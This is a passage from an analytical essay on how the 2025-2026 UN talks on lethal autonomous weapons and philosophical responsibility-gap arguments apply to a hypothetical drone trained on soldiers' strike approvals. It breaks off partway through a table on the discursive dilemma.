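The GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed on the version of 18 December 2025, with every part open to change until the whole was settled. Under that version, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The commander in the lorry case therefore could not stop the drone counting as autonomous by restricting it to supply vehicles on one stretch of road. Giving the drone 20,000 examples, as the contractor did, is a less exact way of setting the same parameters, so it would be odd if that changed the drone's status.

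The December text also prohibits using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. A more practical clause asks states to ensure that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control the effects, partly by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. This puts the burden on the commander. Even if one of the forty operators could have predicted the strike on the farm lorry, her prediction would not have satisfied the clause unless someone had passed it on to the commander.

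Such limits do more to control how much harm a weapon can do than who suffers it. If the commander had allowed only two attacks, the drone could not have destroyed ten farm lorries by mistake, but its first attack would have been no less likely to kill a farmer.

Only one clause mentions machine learning. Under it, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". These parameters presumably include the area, the time and the types of targets. The clause covers changes that the system makes to its own task, such as a drone extending its patrol to the next valley during the night.

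This clause doesn't cover the lorry case. The contractor trained the model, the ministry accepted it, and nothing about it changed after that, so the drone could kill the driver without breaching the clause.

The clause might not cover all learning during use. Suppose the drone adjusted its scores after each strike and by the third night had become much more likely to attack parked vehicles. It would still search for supply vehicles on the same road during the same hours, so whether it had modified a "mission parameter" would depend on how broadly one reads the term.

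Several other provisions do apply to learning before deployment, although none of them was written with soldiers' preferences in view:

| Provision in the December 2025 text | What it could require in the lorry case |
|---|---|
| Take the prohibitions and measures into account in design, development and use | The contractor plans the training so that the commander will be able to anticipate the effects |
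| Review modifications that significantly affect targeting | The ministry examines the drone again if the contractor retrains it on new marks |
| Understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, through testing and realistic simulation | The ministry tests the drone on traffic like that in the commander's region |
| Train and instruct the chain of command | The commander learns where the training scenes came from and what they left out |
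| Prevent and reduce unintended bias, including bias in data sets | The contractor checks whether one brigade's habits have distorted the marks |
| Prevent and reduce automation bias | The ministry checks whether operators accept the drone's proposals too readily |

The first of these is worded as a "must" and the others as things that states "should" do, in addition to a general recommendation to review new weapons for legality. States need to address the two kinds of bias only "as much as possible".

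The provision on data sets comes closest to covering the forty operators, but it is hard to apply to their marks because someone has to decide what the right answer was before calling an approval biased. It also covers only *unintended* bias. An army that deliberately chose its most aggressive brigade could argue that the bias was intended, though the prohibition on unlawful attacks would still apply.

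The text requires states to have ways of investigating incidents that may have broken the law. An investigator would probably ask for records of who supplied the training judgements, what instructions they received and how often they disagreed, but the text does not require anyone to make such records. In the lorry case, the marks exist only because the contractor happened to keep them.

### Is a judgement before activation enough?

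The GGE met for the last time under this mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and debated human control for much of the second day. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) has an unofficial transcript of that day's afternoon, made by speech-recognition software, so the delegates' exact words may have differed.

The chair proposed changing "human judgement and control", which earlier drafts required, to "control and human judgment". A second sentence in his proposal would allow people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", based on the anticipated effects of the attack, that using the weapon would comply with IHL.

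The change in word order mattered to several states. Israel thought the older phrase could easily be read as a demand for continuous human control. Pakistan objected that if "human" described only the judgement, readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. Belgium pointed out that the older phrase was already a compromise for states that had wanted "meaningful human control".

Israel made the clearest case for control before use. It argued that people can exercise judgement through "system design, operational parameters, mission planning and activation", without supervising the weapon throughout an operation. It also wanted to delete the words "provided they determine" from the paragraph under discussion, because it thought they might require a human decision for each use. It said the paragraph should require the weapon's use to comply with IHL and leave open how states achieve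 this.

If system design counts, the operators' marks could be part of the judgement the law requires. Israel was speaking of autonomous weapons in general and didn't mention this kind of training, but its argument suits the lorry drone better than any other position in the debate because it would let an army rely on decisions taken long before the attack. The argument is also demanding, because if the outcome is what matters, an army can't use 20,000 careful marks to excuse a drone that can't tell farmers from soldiers.

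Norway replied that a determination before activation is sometimes but not always enough. It cited Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war, whose duty of constant care requires attackers to reassess as circumstances change. Norway concluded that people must "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgements through the system. It explained that this doesn't require constant direct control, but if the law requires a judgement at a particular moment, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment.

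Pakistan worried that the determination would become a substitute for control. Under the chair's wording, a state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully, whether or not it could restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. The people in the lorry case took a good deal of care, but after activation it is not clear that any of them had the capacity to prevent the strike.

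Sri Lanka went further and called the word "indirect" a legal loophole, because it could reduce control to "pre-mission programming or remote oversight". Sri Lanka's position would rule out relying on training, but it would also threaten weapons that few states want to give up. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds, before anybody has time to intervene. It was responding mainly to Ireland, which had proposed that people keep the capacity to act "throughout the operation of the system". Finland, also responding mainly to Ireland, pointed out that every weapon has a point after which people can no longer call off an attack, and added that an autonomous weapon's own software might still be able to abort it.

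This is a good objection to a universal rule, but a supply road differs from air defence because the lorry drone may patrol for hours, so a commander has time to receive new information and recall the drone. Whether a judgement before activation is enough therefore depends on the mission, and several governments made a similar point about context.

### Control over what?

The ICRC agreed that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but said people must control its effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". They can do so by limiting where and when the weapon operates, what it may attack and how often, and by keeping the ability to deactivate it. The ICRC regarded these measures as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, although the details would vary.

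On the ICRC's account, the forty operators' marks matter only if they help someone anticipate and limit what the drone does on that road on that night. If the commander doesn't know enough about that night's traffic, the operators' experience elsewhere can't make up for it. This account also leaves open whether training counts as control. An army can use any training method, as long as the people using the weapon can control the result.

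The United Kingdom wanted a broader account. It described controls on both the weapon and the way armed forces use it, and warned against focusing on responsibility at "a single point in the lifecycle". People still have to make the legal judgements, and the controls put those judgements into effect. Training could be one of those controls, alongside testing, rules for operators and limits on the mission. But under the UK's reading of Additional Protocol I, the legal judgements concern an attack's expected effects and military advantage, and an operator looking at an old recording cannot weigh the advantage of an attack that nobody has planned yet.

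Canada also accepted that control can be direct or indirect, and that it can be exercised before or during an attack. It wanted the text to refer to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate, and it did not regard the listed measures as duties that always apply together. Singapore similarly stressed that the legal standard is forward-looking and doesn't require perfect prediction. That seems fair to commanders, who can't know everything about any weapon. But it leaves open whether it was reasonable, in the case of the lorry drone, to rely on a model without local tests that the army could have run.

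The United States considered three measures always necessary: a responsible human chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. In response to Ireland's concern that a long time may pass between a human judgement and the weapon's effects, it proposed measures "to the extent feasible" to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, or to monitor the weapon and intervene. It also noted that the people who can limit a weapon's effects may not be the ones responsible for its use. This is true of the contractor's engineers, who chose how the model would learn from the marks but had no part in the operation.

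Suppose the commander learns an hour after activation that farmers have begun harvesting along the road. If diligence at launch is enough, the commander has already done what the rule requires. Norway and Pakistan would want the commander to have some way to act on the news. The American proposal would require that only as far as feasible, so a jammed radio link might excuse the commander.

### Who may change the mission?

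By September, the clause on modification required that any substantial change to the mission parameters be "executed or authorized" by a human. The United Arab Emirates supported it. The United States called it problematic in practice and in law but gave no details that afternoon. China feared that it might require constant human control or prevent people from delegating authority to a weapon. China's hesitation is notable because in 2018 it had made a weapon's ability to evolve part of its definition.

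Israel proposed to prohibit only modifications that would violate IHL. It said lawful software updates may take place within limits set beforehand, without a person approving each one in real time. This would spare armies pointless approvals, such as when a drone adjusts its route in a strong wind. But people may not know whether a change in targeting is lawful until the weapon has acted on it, and a human check is most useful before then.

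Belgium objected that the wording on the screen would let someone who worked for the weapon's manufacturer approve a change of mission that the weapon proposed. It wanted the authorisation to come from a human operating the system.

Its point also applies to preference training. Suppose the contractor sends an update during the patrol that lowers the drone's firing threshold from 80 to 70 per cent. The drone would have spared the farm lorry at a predicted approval of 73 per cent, but now attacks it. A human authorised the change, but the commander may not know about it. Belgium's amendment would help if the threshold counts as a mission parameter, but not if the contractor had chosen 70 per cent before delivery, because then there would be no change to authorise.

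### The chair's reading of "targets"

On the last evening, before the group adopted its report, the chair put some shared understandings on record. According to the United Nations' unofficial transcript, he said that the definition depended on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to base it on the system's purpose or primary function. A drone that can select and attack targets by itself therefore seems to fall within the definition even if its makers intended it mainly for reconnaissance.

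He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If people name only a class of targets and the system decides which objects in that class to attack, the system still falls within the definition.

This matters for the lorry case because "enemy supply vehicles on this road" is a class. If the commander had instead identified six lorries crossing a bridge and sent the drone after them, those six would have been a specific group. The operators' marks taught the drone how to choose among vehicles, but they didn't create a specific group either. The drone falls under the definition because it makes that choice.

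Turkey then stated for the record that the clause on mission parameters should not prevent a weapon from carrying out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human had already authorised. It added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data sets. For a preference-trained weapon, the training data include the soldiers' marks, so another government might know that an army had trained its drone on soldiers' approvals but be unable to find out what they had approved. This was Turkey's understanding alone, and the chair agreed only to include the statement in the record.

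### What the final report left out

The group agreed its report overnight. The talks ran into Saturday because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", but the official date is Friday 4 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft circulated only the day before.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that, at the end of the talks, states dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and design and development from the text. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support. The adopted text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply.

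The four lost terms were not in the December text but had entered the draft by July. In August the ICRC called it essential to keep them, arguing that they helped give practical effect to the prohibition on indiscriminate attacks. It also argued that human control is meaningful only if a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way.

For a preference-trained weapon, the terms would have covered different things. Predictability and reliability concern what the drone does, and an army can test both without knowing how the model works. Explainability concerns why the drone acts as it does, which is much harder to establish from a network fitted to 20,000 marks. Traceability would presumably help an investigator connect the strike with the people and decisions behind it.

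One reasonable argument against requiring explainability is that a commander may be able to use a thoroughly tested drone lawfully even if nobody can explain it. But this argument relies on the drone being predictable and reliable, so it doesn't explain why states would also remove the words "predictable" and "reliable". A government could answer that the duty to anticipate effects already covers both, which is partly right, but a general duty gives a ministry less guidance on what to test.

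Losing the phrase "design and development" may matter more for training by example. The December text required states to take its rules into account at those stages, when operators mark scenes and engineers choose a model. Some of that requirement seems to have survived in different wording. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records the chair telling delegates that the adopted measures apply at various stages of a weapon's life cycle and rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A ministry could hardly meet that requirement for the lorry drone without examining how it had learned.

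Accounts of the report's legal scope also differ slightly. Human Rights Watch says the group narrowed it from all international law to IHL. The chair spoke of control to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase the United States had proposed. Norway thought this phrase meant much the same as the broader wording and would include human rights law where it applies in war.

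The text is not binding, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* points out, so these changes did not alter states' existing obligations. They did change the starting point for any later agreement. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, though it still considered the result a solid basis for negotiation. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions. It called human control important and wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods, which would presumably let each decide how much weight to give to training.

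### The mandate of November 2026

The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the GGE should continue. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules by then, including 70 of the treaty's 128 full members. That is about 55 per cent of the membership, which isn't enough under a consensus rule. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, backed a call for negotiations.

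The conference ran from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday the 21st. Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the participants settled on "develop" instead, and that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Thöni expected the next talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate.

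The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Such a ban could cover a weapon that learned its behaviour before deployment if people could not predict its effects, but it would not forbid training on soldiers' approvals in itself.

Under the new mandate, the experts have two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and can recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a legally binding instrument was "still open", Anews reports, but the conference did not commit states to one.

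## Does the responsibility-gap argument still hold when the machine learned from people?

States in the CCW agree that humans remain responsible for decisions to use autonomous weapons. Matthias and Sparrow, the philosophers who developed the idea of a responsibility gap, doubted that anyone could apply such a principle fairly. They wrote about machines that learn, but did not consider weapons that learn from soldiers' judgements.

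### Matthias: no responsibility without control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines. A manual describes what a device will do in normal use. If the device behaves as specified, the operator is responsible for the results; otherwise, the manufacturer is. For example, a man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. On this view, the manual transfers control to the operator, who can predict what the device will do and decide how to use it.

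Learning machines upset this arrangement. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has control over it, which means that she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives.
2. When a machine learns, its behaviour depends on its experience as well as on what its makers wrote.
3. Neither its makers nor its operator can then fully predict or check its behaviour, so for some of its actions nobody has enough control.
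4. It would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.
5. Society will not give up such machines, so it has to deal with the gap.

Most of Matthias's examples are machines that learn while they work. In one, a Mars rover stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and later drives into a hole. The programmer can say that the software was sound and that the rover's decision drew on data it had collected after landing. That defence doesn't apply to the farm-lorry drone, which learned nothing after the ministry accepted it.

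Another part of the paper does apply. Matthias points out that people can train a neural network to make distinctions they couldn't write down as a rule, and that nobody can then look inside the network to see what it has stored or what is missing. One of his examples is a system that learned to recognise lung-cancer cells in microscope images, for use in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and took less care to prevent false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if the machine's limits were clearly known beforehand. The lorry drone is a similar case, with a trained model and a threshold that someone chose.

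However, Matthias accepts that people can study a finished network indirectly, by testing it. He says that even this doesn't fully work for a machine that never stops changing. An army that freezes the model therefore weakens the third premise, because it can measure the error rate before anyone uses the weapon. Matthias doesn't regard such figures as an answer. He writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors. Some of his critics disagree with him on this point.

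### Sparrow: three candidates and no culprit

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, an article with the same title as Article 36's later paper, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. There was no targeting error. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but they don't justify the attack. Sparrow asks whom we should try for the war crime, and his argument can be set out like this:

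1. To fight a just war, an army must ensure that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they can't predict or control the choices of an autonomous machine.
3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence what such a machine does but don't determine it.
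4. The machine is not responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. It is therefore unethical to use these weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the people an army kills. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

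The fifth premise is implicit, and training on people calls it into question by adding the training operator as a candidate for responsibility. It also makes it less clear that the drone is autonomous in Sparrow's sense. He says existing autonomous weapons are still like long-range artillery, where a commander accepts the risk of stray shells and answers for them. The responsibility gap arises when a machine really chooses its own targets, based on ends that are in some sense its own. An agent whose actions are determined by other people's ends is not autonomous on this definition. The drone got whatever ends it has from the forty operators and the contractor, and it had no way to revise them.

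Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues that such weapons can select targets only on the basis of the moral and legal judgements of a few people, namely the programmers, the commanders and perhaps their political masters. In the lorry case we should add the operators. The strike that killed the driver came from many people's judgements, even though none of them had judged this lorry, so Sparrow's argument applies less well to the drone than to the aircraft in his example. Matthias's argument requires only that the machine be unpredictable, so it is the more serious challenge here.

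### Is the training operator responsible?

The first section described an operator who approved strikes on a dozen parked lorries. She didn't know about the strike on the farm lorry, and she couldn't have known where the army would use the weapon or which threshold the contractor would set. If the army had told her only that she was in a study of night-time recordings, she wouldn't even have known that she was training a weapon.

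Suppose the person knew that her choices would train a weapon. She then intended it to attack the vehicles she would attack herself. She would not have attacked a farmer, so the weapon's strike on one went against her intention. Oddly, this makes her more responsible for the weapon's lawful strikes than for its mistakes.

Like anyone, she could foresee that the weapon would sometimes make mistakes. But to foresee this one, she would have needed to know what was in the other recordings and what the model had learned from them. If every armed lorry in the collection was parked by a road at night, the contractor was much better placed to notice than she was, having seen only one scene in forty.

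It is therefore hard to blame her for the driver's death, though we would judge her differently if she had marked the scenes differently. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann 2023) distinguishes easy cases, in which someone uses a weapon as a tool for a crime, from hard cases, in which nobody acted intentionally or carelessly. One of its easy cases is an engineer who deliberately programs a weapon to target civilians. An operator who approved strikes on obviously civilian vehicles, hoping the model would copy her, would have done much the same thing. An operator who pressed "approve" 500 times without looking would have been careless and would deserve blame for that, even if nobody could show that her marks made the difference. The training operator is therefore a candidate for blame in some cases, but the original lorry case remains hard.

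Sparrow compares blaming programmers for what an autonomous machine does to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. The comparison fits the operators better than the programmers in one respect, because operators, like parents, teach by example. But parents have years to see and correct a child's mistakes, while the operator spent perhaps fifty hours on recordings and never saw the weapon act. If parents are excused because they no longer control their children, the operator surely should be too.

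Another reason we stop blaming parents is that an adult child can take the blame instead, which a weapon can't do. Sparrow recognises this problem and compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't control but are too young to be responsible for them. He doesn't claim that child soldiers are unreliable, and writes that sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height.

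### Responsibility for taking a known risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison with child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that he and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. Similarly, someone who gives a learner driver the keys to a car and lets them drive alone isn't excused because the learner is almost competent. Likewise, they argue, people who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible for its unjust killings.

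Miller similarly holds that if politicians and commanders use a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable, they are morally responsible for the harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who have the same information share that responsibility. One of his examples is a weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one. In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, a policy note from April 2025, he says there is no moral responsibility gap, even if there is a legal one. The later article says only that there is "arguably" no moral gap.

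This reply depends on what people should have known. The commander in the lorry case knew that any weapon, even a rifle, can go wrong. Blaming the commander requires something more specific, such as a warning the commander ignored or an obvious question the commander didn't ask. One such question seems to be whether anyone had tested the drone in that region. However, the commander had followed the instructions and may reasonably have assumed that the ministry had done this testing.

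Simpson and Müller have a good answer to this. They say that if engineers build a bridge to the legal standard, with no reason to think the standard is too low, and the bridge collapses because it was, the moral responsibility is public. In the lorry case, the ministry's staff followed their procedures, but somebody wrote procedures that allowed an army to use the drone in a region where nobody had tested it. On this view, responsibility seems to lie with the people who set the standard, and we don't have to pretend that the operators or the commander knew something they didn't.

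But the ministry might have set a good standard, and the drone might have met it. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a product must achieve its *tolerance level*. A well-built bridge can still collapse in a once-in-300-years flood, and then nobody is to blame. With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product meets the standard. If a patient hallucinates after taking the malaria drug mefloquine, we need to know how many other patients did too. The seller may owe compensation, but it isn't to blame if the drug is valuable overall and such reactions are no more common than the standard allows.

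Simpson and Müller set two conditions for autonomous weapons. The risk of unjust death for non-combatants must be lower than with an all-human force, and as low as is technologically feasible. A weapon that met both conditions might still kill some civilians, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths. Simpson and Müller accept this and call it a *blameworthiness gap*.

So their reply also leaves a responsibility gap, and whether that gap is acceptable depends on Sparrow's first premise. Suppose human crews would wrongly kill ten farmers a year on these roads, six of them through carelessness. A well-tested drone would wrongly kill four, with nobody at fault. Simpson and Müller would allow the drone if no safer one was feasible. Sparrow's principle counts against it because its wrongful killings typically leave nobody to blame, but following that principle would mean six more dead farmers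 a year, which would be hard to defend to people who live along the road.

A defender of Sparrow could reply that an army has little reason to reduce four deaths to three if nobody ever gets the blame. That is a fair worry, but the second condition addresses it if a regulator enforces that condition. Matthias would object that we can't tell from a low error rate who is responsible for an error. For Simpson and Müller, whether anybody is to blame depends partly on that rate.

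They may be too optimistic about how easily a weapon could meet their conditions. They suggest that robots patrolling areas where Islamic State was known to operate could attack only pick-ups with heavy guns mounted on the back. That might work with a written rule and a good recogniser, but a model trained on soldiers' approvals could learn to respond to something other than the gun.

### The choice to activate

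A related reply focuses on the person who switches the weapon on. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines an automatic car factory that runs whenever someone presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots change the design and finish the car without it. Calderonio grants that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button responsible for the whole result, which they could neither foresee nor control. But he denies that the robots acted. In his view, they executed a program that ran only because someone pressed the button.

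He applies this to Sparrow's weapon. The commander could choose whether to activate it and could foresee that it might make mistakes, so the commander's decision was "the last relevant will" behind the harm. He also rejects the comparison with grown-up children, because an AI system never leaves its users' care and needs a person to start it every time. Calderonio thinks the comparison probably still suits programmers. If so, it would also suit the training operators, who have no say in whether the weapon is used.

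Matthias defines control as requiring a free choice and knowledge of the relevant facts. Activation gives the commander a free choice, but very little knowledge beyond the fact that weapons make mistakes. A commander who doesn't know how the drone treats parked lorries can freely choose whether to use it without understanding what the choice involves. This reply is much stronger if the commander had seen test results, or could easily have asked for them.

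Being the last person to decide is also not enough for blame. The strike depended just as much on the official who accepted the drone for the ministry, and that official may have had months to consider it and technical staff to help. The length of the patrol also matters. If the commander presses the button once and the weapon makes ten attacks overnight, the decision to activate it does little to explain any one of them. Calderonio writes that his argument may narrow the gap without entirely closing it, which seems about right.

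### The dog handler

*What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, a training tool for project teams in the UK's Ministry of Defence, takes a comparison between autonomous weapons and dogs from Deane Baker's book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* If a dog unexpectedly attacks someone, its owner is accountable, even though the owner didn't control the dog at that moment. The authorities may have the dog killed, but for public safety, not as a punishment. According to the training tool, accountability is never in doubt with a pet, a police dog or an army dog, because the owner or handler has to answer for it. The trainer, or even the breeder, may also face questions.

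The analogy is persuasive when the same person trains and handles the dog. In the lorry case, a contractor built the drone, forty strangers trained it, and the commander took charge of it that night. A handler who has worked with a dog for months knows how it reacts to children and traffic, but the commander had never seen the drone react to anything.

The training tool considers a similar problem. Suppose you look after a dog for a new neighbour, who leaves a note about its meals and its favourite toy. If the dog bites someone, you are accountable, but the neighbour shares accountability if the note left out something important, such as the dog's dislike of postmen. Similarly, a contractor who knew that all the recordings came from one region and didn't tell the commander would share accountability with the commander.

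The analogy is less helpful if the neighbour didn't know either. The dog may never have met a postman, just as the drone's training may never have included an unarmed lorry parked at night. You would still have to explain what happened and perhaps pay for the postman's treatment, but you would hardly deserve blame unless you should have asked more questions before taking the dog. The analogy shows that someone can always be made to answer for a weapon, but not that someone is always at fault.

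The neighbour's note serves the same purpose as Matthias's manual because it tells the new keeper what to expect. Nobody can write a complete manual for a preference-trained weapon, but a contractor could tell the commander which kinds of scene the operators had marked, which were missing, and how often the drone had fired at harmless vehicles in tests. The commander would then have much more of the control that Matthias requires and less of an excuse.

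### Does it matter if nobody is to blame?

Calderonio lists Tigard (2021) and Königs (2022) among the philosophers who reject the gap altogether. Oimann thinks that people disagree about whether the gap exists partly because they apply "responsibility" to different things, such as a weapon's design, production or use. They also differ about what these weapons are like, and some confuse the gap with the problem of many hands. In the lorry case, two people could both be right if one says there is no gap because the ministry should have required a local test, and the other says there is one because nobody decided to kill the driver.

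One could also accept the gap but deny that it matters. We already live with accidents that are nobody's fault. Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle from Earth by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. A government could treat the driver's death the same way and compensate his family.

But an army sent the weapon to that road to destroy vehicles, so the death was not simply bad luck. The family could also be compensated without learning who was responsible or why he died, and Sparrow says they are entitled to know both. And if trained weapons protected officers from blame, armies would have a reason to prefer those weapons even when they were no safer than human crews. These objections concern explanation and prevention as much as blame, so finding someone to blame would not fully answer them.

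### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate these concerns into four gaps. In a *culpability gap*, which they think is the one Matthias described, nobody can fairly be blamed. In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved can't properly understand or explain their own part in what happened. In a *public accountability gap*, public bodies can't explain their decisions to citizens. In an *active responsibility gap*, people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't act on it.

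Applied to the lorry case, the replies do roughly the following:

| Reply | Culpability | Moral accountability | Public accountability | Active responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the training operator | Only if she was careless or malicious | She can explain her marks, but not the strike | Little help | Helps if she knew what the marks were for |
| Known risk (Simpson and Müller; Miller) | Restored if someone took an unacceptable risk | Officials can explain the risk they accepted | Helps if the ministry has to defend its standard | Restored for those who must test and regulate |
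| Activation (Calderonio) | Restored if the commander knew enough | The commander can explain the mission, but not the choice of lorry | Little help | Gives the commander a reason to ask questions |
| Dog handler (Baker) | Restored if someone withheld a warning or failed to ask | Trainers and handlers each explain their part | Identifies who has to answer | Restored for the handler, and partly for trainers |
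| The gap doesn't matter | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |

The known-risk reply does the most to prevent deaths, because it gives people duties before the weapon is used. Its weakness is that no one is to blame once everyone has performed those duties well. The activation reply depends on the known-risk reply, since the commander's choice means little without information about the risk.

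Training on people makes the most difference to moral accountability. The forty operators can tell an investigator what they saw in a recording and why they approved the strike, if they remember. This is a real advantage over a machine that learned by trial and error, such as Matthias's rover, which nobody can ask why it treated a patch of ground as safe. But the operators can explain only their own judgements. An inquiry could tell the driver's family why a soldier approved a strike on another lorry months earlier, but that might have little to do with why the drone fired at his lorry.

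## When many people trained the weapon, is anyone responsible enough to blame?

Everyone in the lorry case has a partial excuse, but this may have little to do with machine learning. Forty clerks who each compiled part of a target list, and a pilot who bombed a farmer because of it, could offer much the same excuses.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) discussed this problem of many hands in modern government, where many officials contribute to each decision. People usually respond by blaming either the person at the top or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to examine what each person did and what excuse each one had.

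In *Accountability in a computerized society*, Nissenbaum (1996) applied the problem to computing. She listed it with three other barriers to accountability: bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software but accept no liability for it. All could come up in an inquiry into the farmer's death. The contractor might call the strike a bug, and the commander might say the drone chose the target.

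Sometimes an investigator can't find out who did what, and better records would help. But she may also know exactly what everyone did and still find that nobody's part was bad enough to deserve blame for a death. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, finds this in oil spills and financial crises. After we have blamed every individual as far as we fairly can, the harm may still be greater than all their faults together. The records in the lorry case are fairly good, since the contractor kept all 20,000 marks, but they don't solve this second problem.

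### "It would have happened anyway"

Suppose an investigator retrains the model forty times, leaving out a different operator each time. The predicted approval for striking the farm lorry stays between 72 and 74 per cent, above the 70 per cent threshold for firing, so every version fires. Each operator can truthfully say that the strike would have happened without her.

Thompson argues that we can't excuse one person because others would have brought about the same result. Each of them could make the same argument, leaving nobody to blame. He borrows a better test from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, under which an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. If two people each start a fire big enough to burn down a house, both acts are causes.

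The test doesn't quite fit the operators, because no one's 500 marks were sufficient for anything. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an existing measure that suits groups better. If N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before a person's action made the difference, her causal responsibility is 1/(N + 1). When a committee votes 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before any one member's vote decided the matter, so each member scores 1/6. When it votes 6 to 5, each member of the majority scores 1.

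Suppose that ten of the forty operators approved most of the parked lorries they saw, and that each one's marks add 0.8 percentage points to the predicted approval of 73. Without the marks of three of these operators, the prediction falls to 70.6 and the drone still fires. Without a fourth operator's marks, it falls to 69.8 and the farmer lives. Each of the ten therefore scores 1/4. Their scores add up to 2.5, so they are not shares of a fixed amount of blame, and an army could not use them to divide a punishment. One operator's effect might also be hard to detect in a real neural network, because retraining it on the same marks from a different random start could change the prediction by more than 0.8 points.

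An operator who made no difference to this strike probably made a difference to others. Suppose that over its service life the drone meets 1,000 vehicles whose predicted approval, without her marks, would be spread evenly between 60 and 80 per cent. If her marks raise each figure by 0.8 points, they push about 40 vehicles over the threshold, and she cannot say of those vehicles, as she can of the farm lorry, that it would have happened anyway.

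Philosophers disagree about cases in which a person's act makes no difference. Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Others find it hard to see what complaint a victim could have against someone whose act left him no worse off. The dispute matters less for the honest operators, who marked their scenes carefully. If they did nothing wrong, we don't need to settle whether they were causes of the strike. It matters much more for the operator who pressed "approve" 500 times without looking, and Parfit's view seems right in her case. She was just as careless even though, by luck, her colleagues' marks would have produced the same strike.

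Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more precisely. We may be unable to say who is responsible for an oil spill but able to say who skipped the usual safety precautions. In the lorry case, one official may have signed the acceptance papers without asking for tests on parked vehicles. She is one of many causes of the death, but she may be almost entirely responsible for the missing test. Being unable to foresee this particular strike would not excuse her, because Thompson requires only that a competent official should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely.

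### A strike that most of the trainers would refuse

Pooling answers to separate questions can also produce a strike that the trainers would refuse, as in the earlier example with three operators and three questions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have written at length about this *discursive dilemma*. A version with two questions shows more clearly how each operator affects the result. Again, each operator would strike only if she answered yes to both questions.

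| | Is the target hostile? | Is the area clear of civilians? | Would she strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
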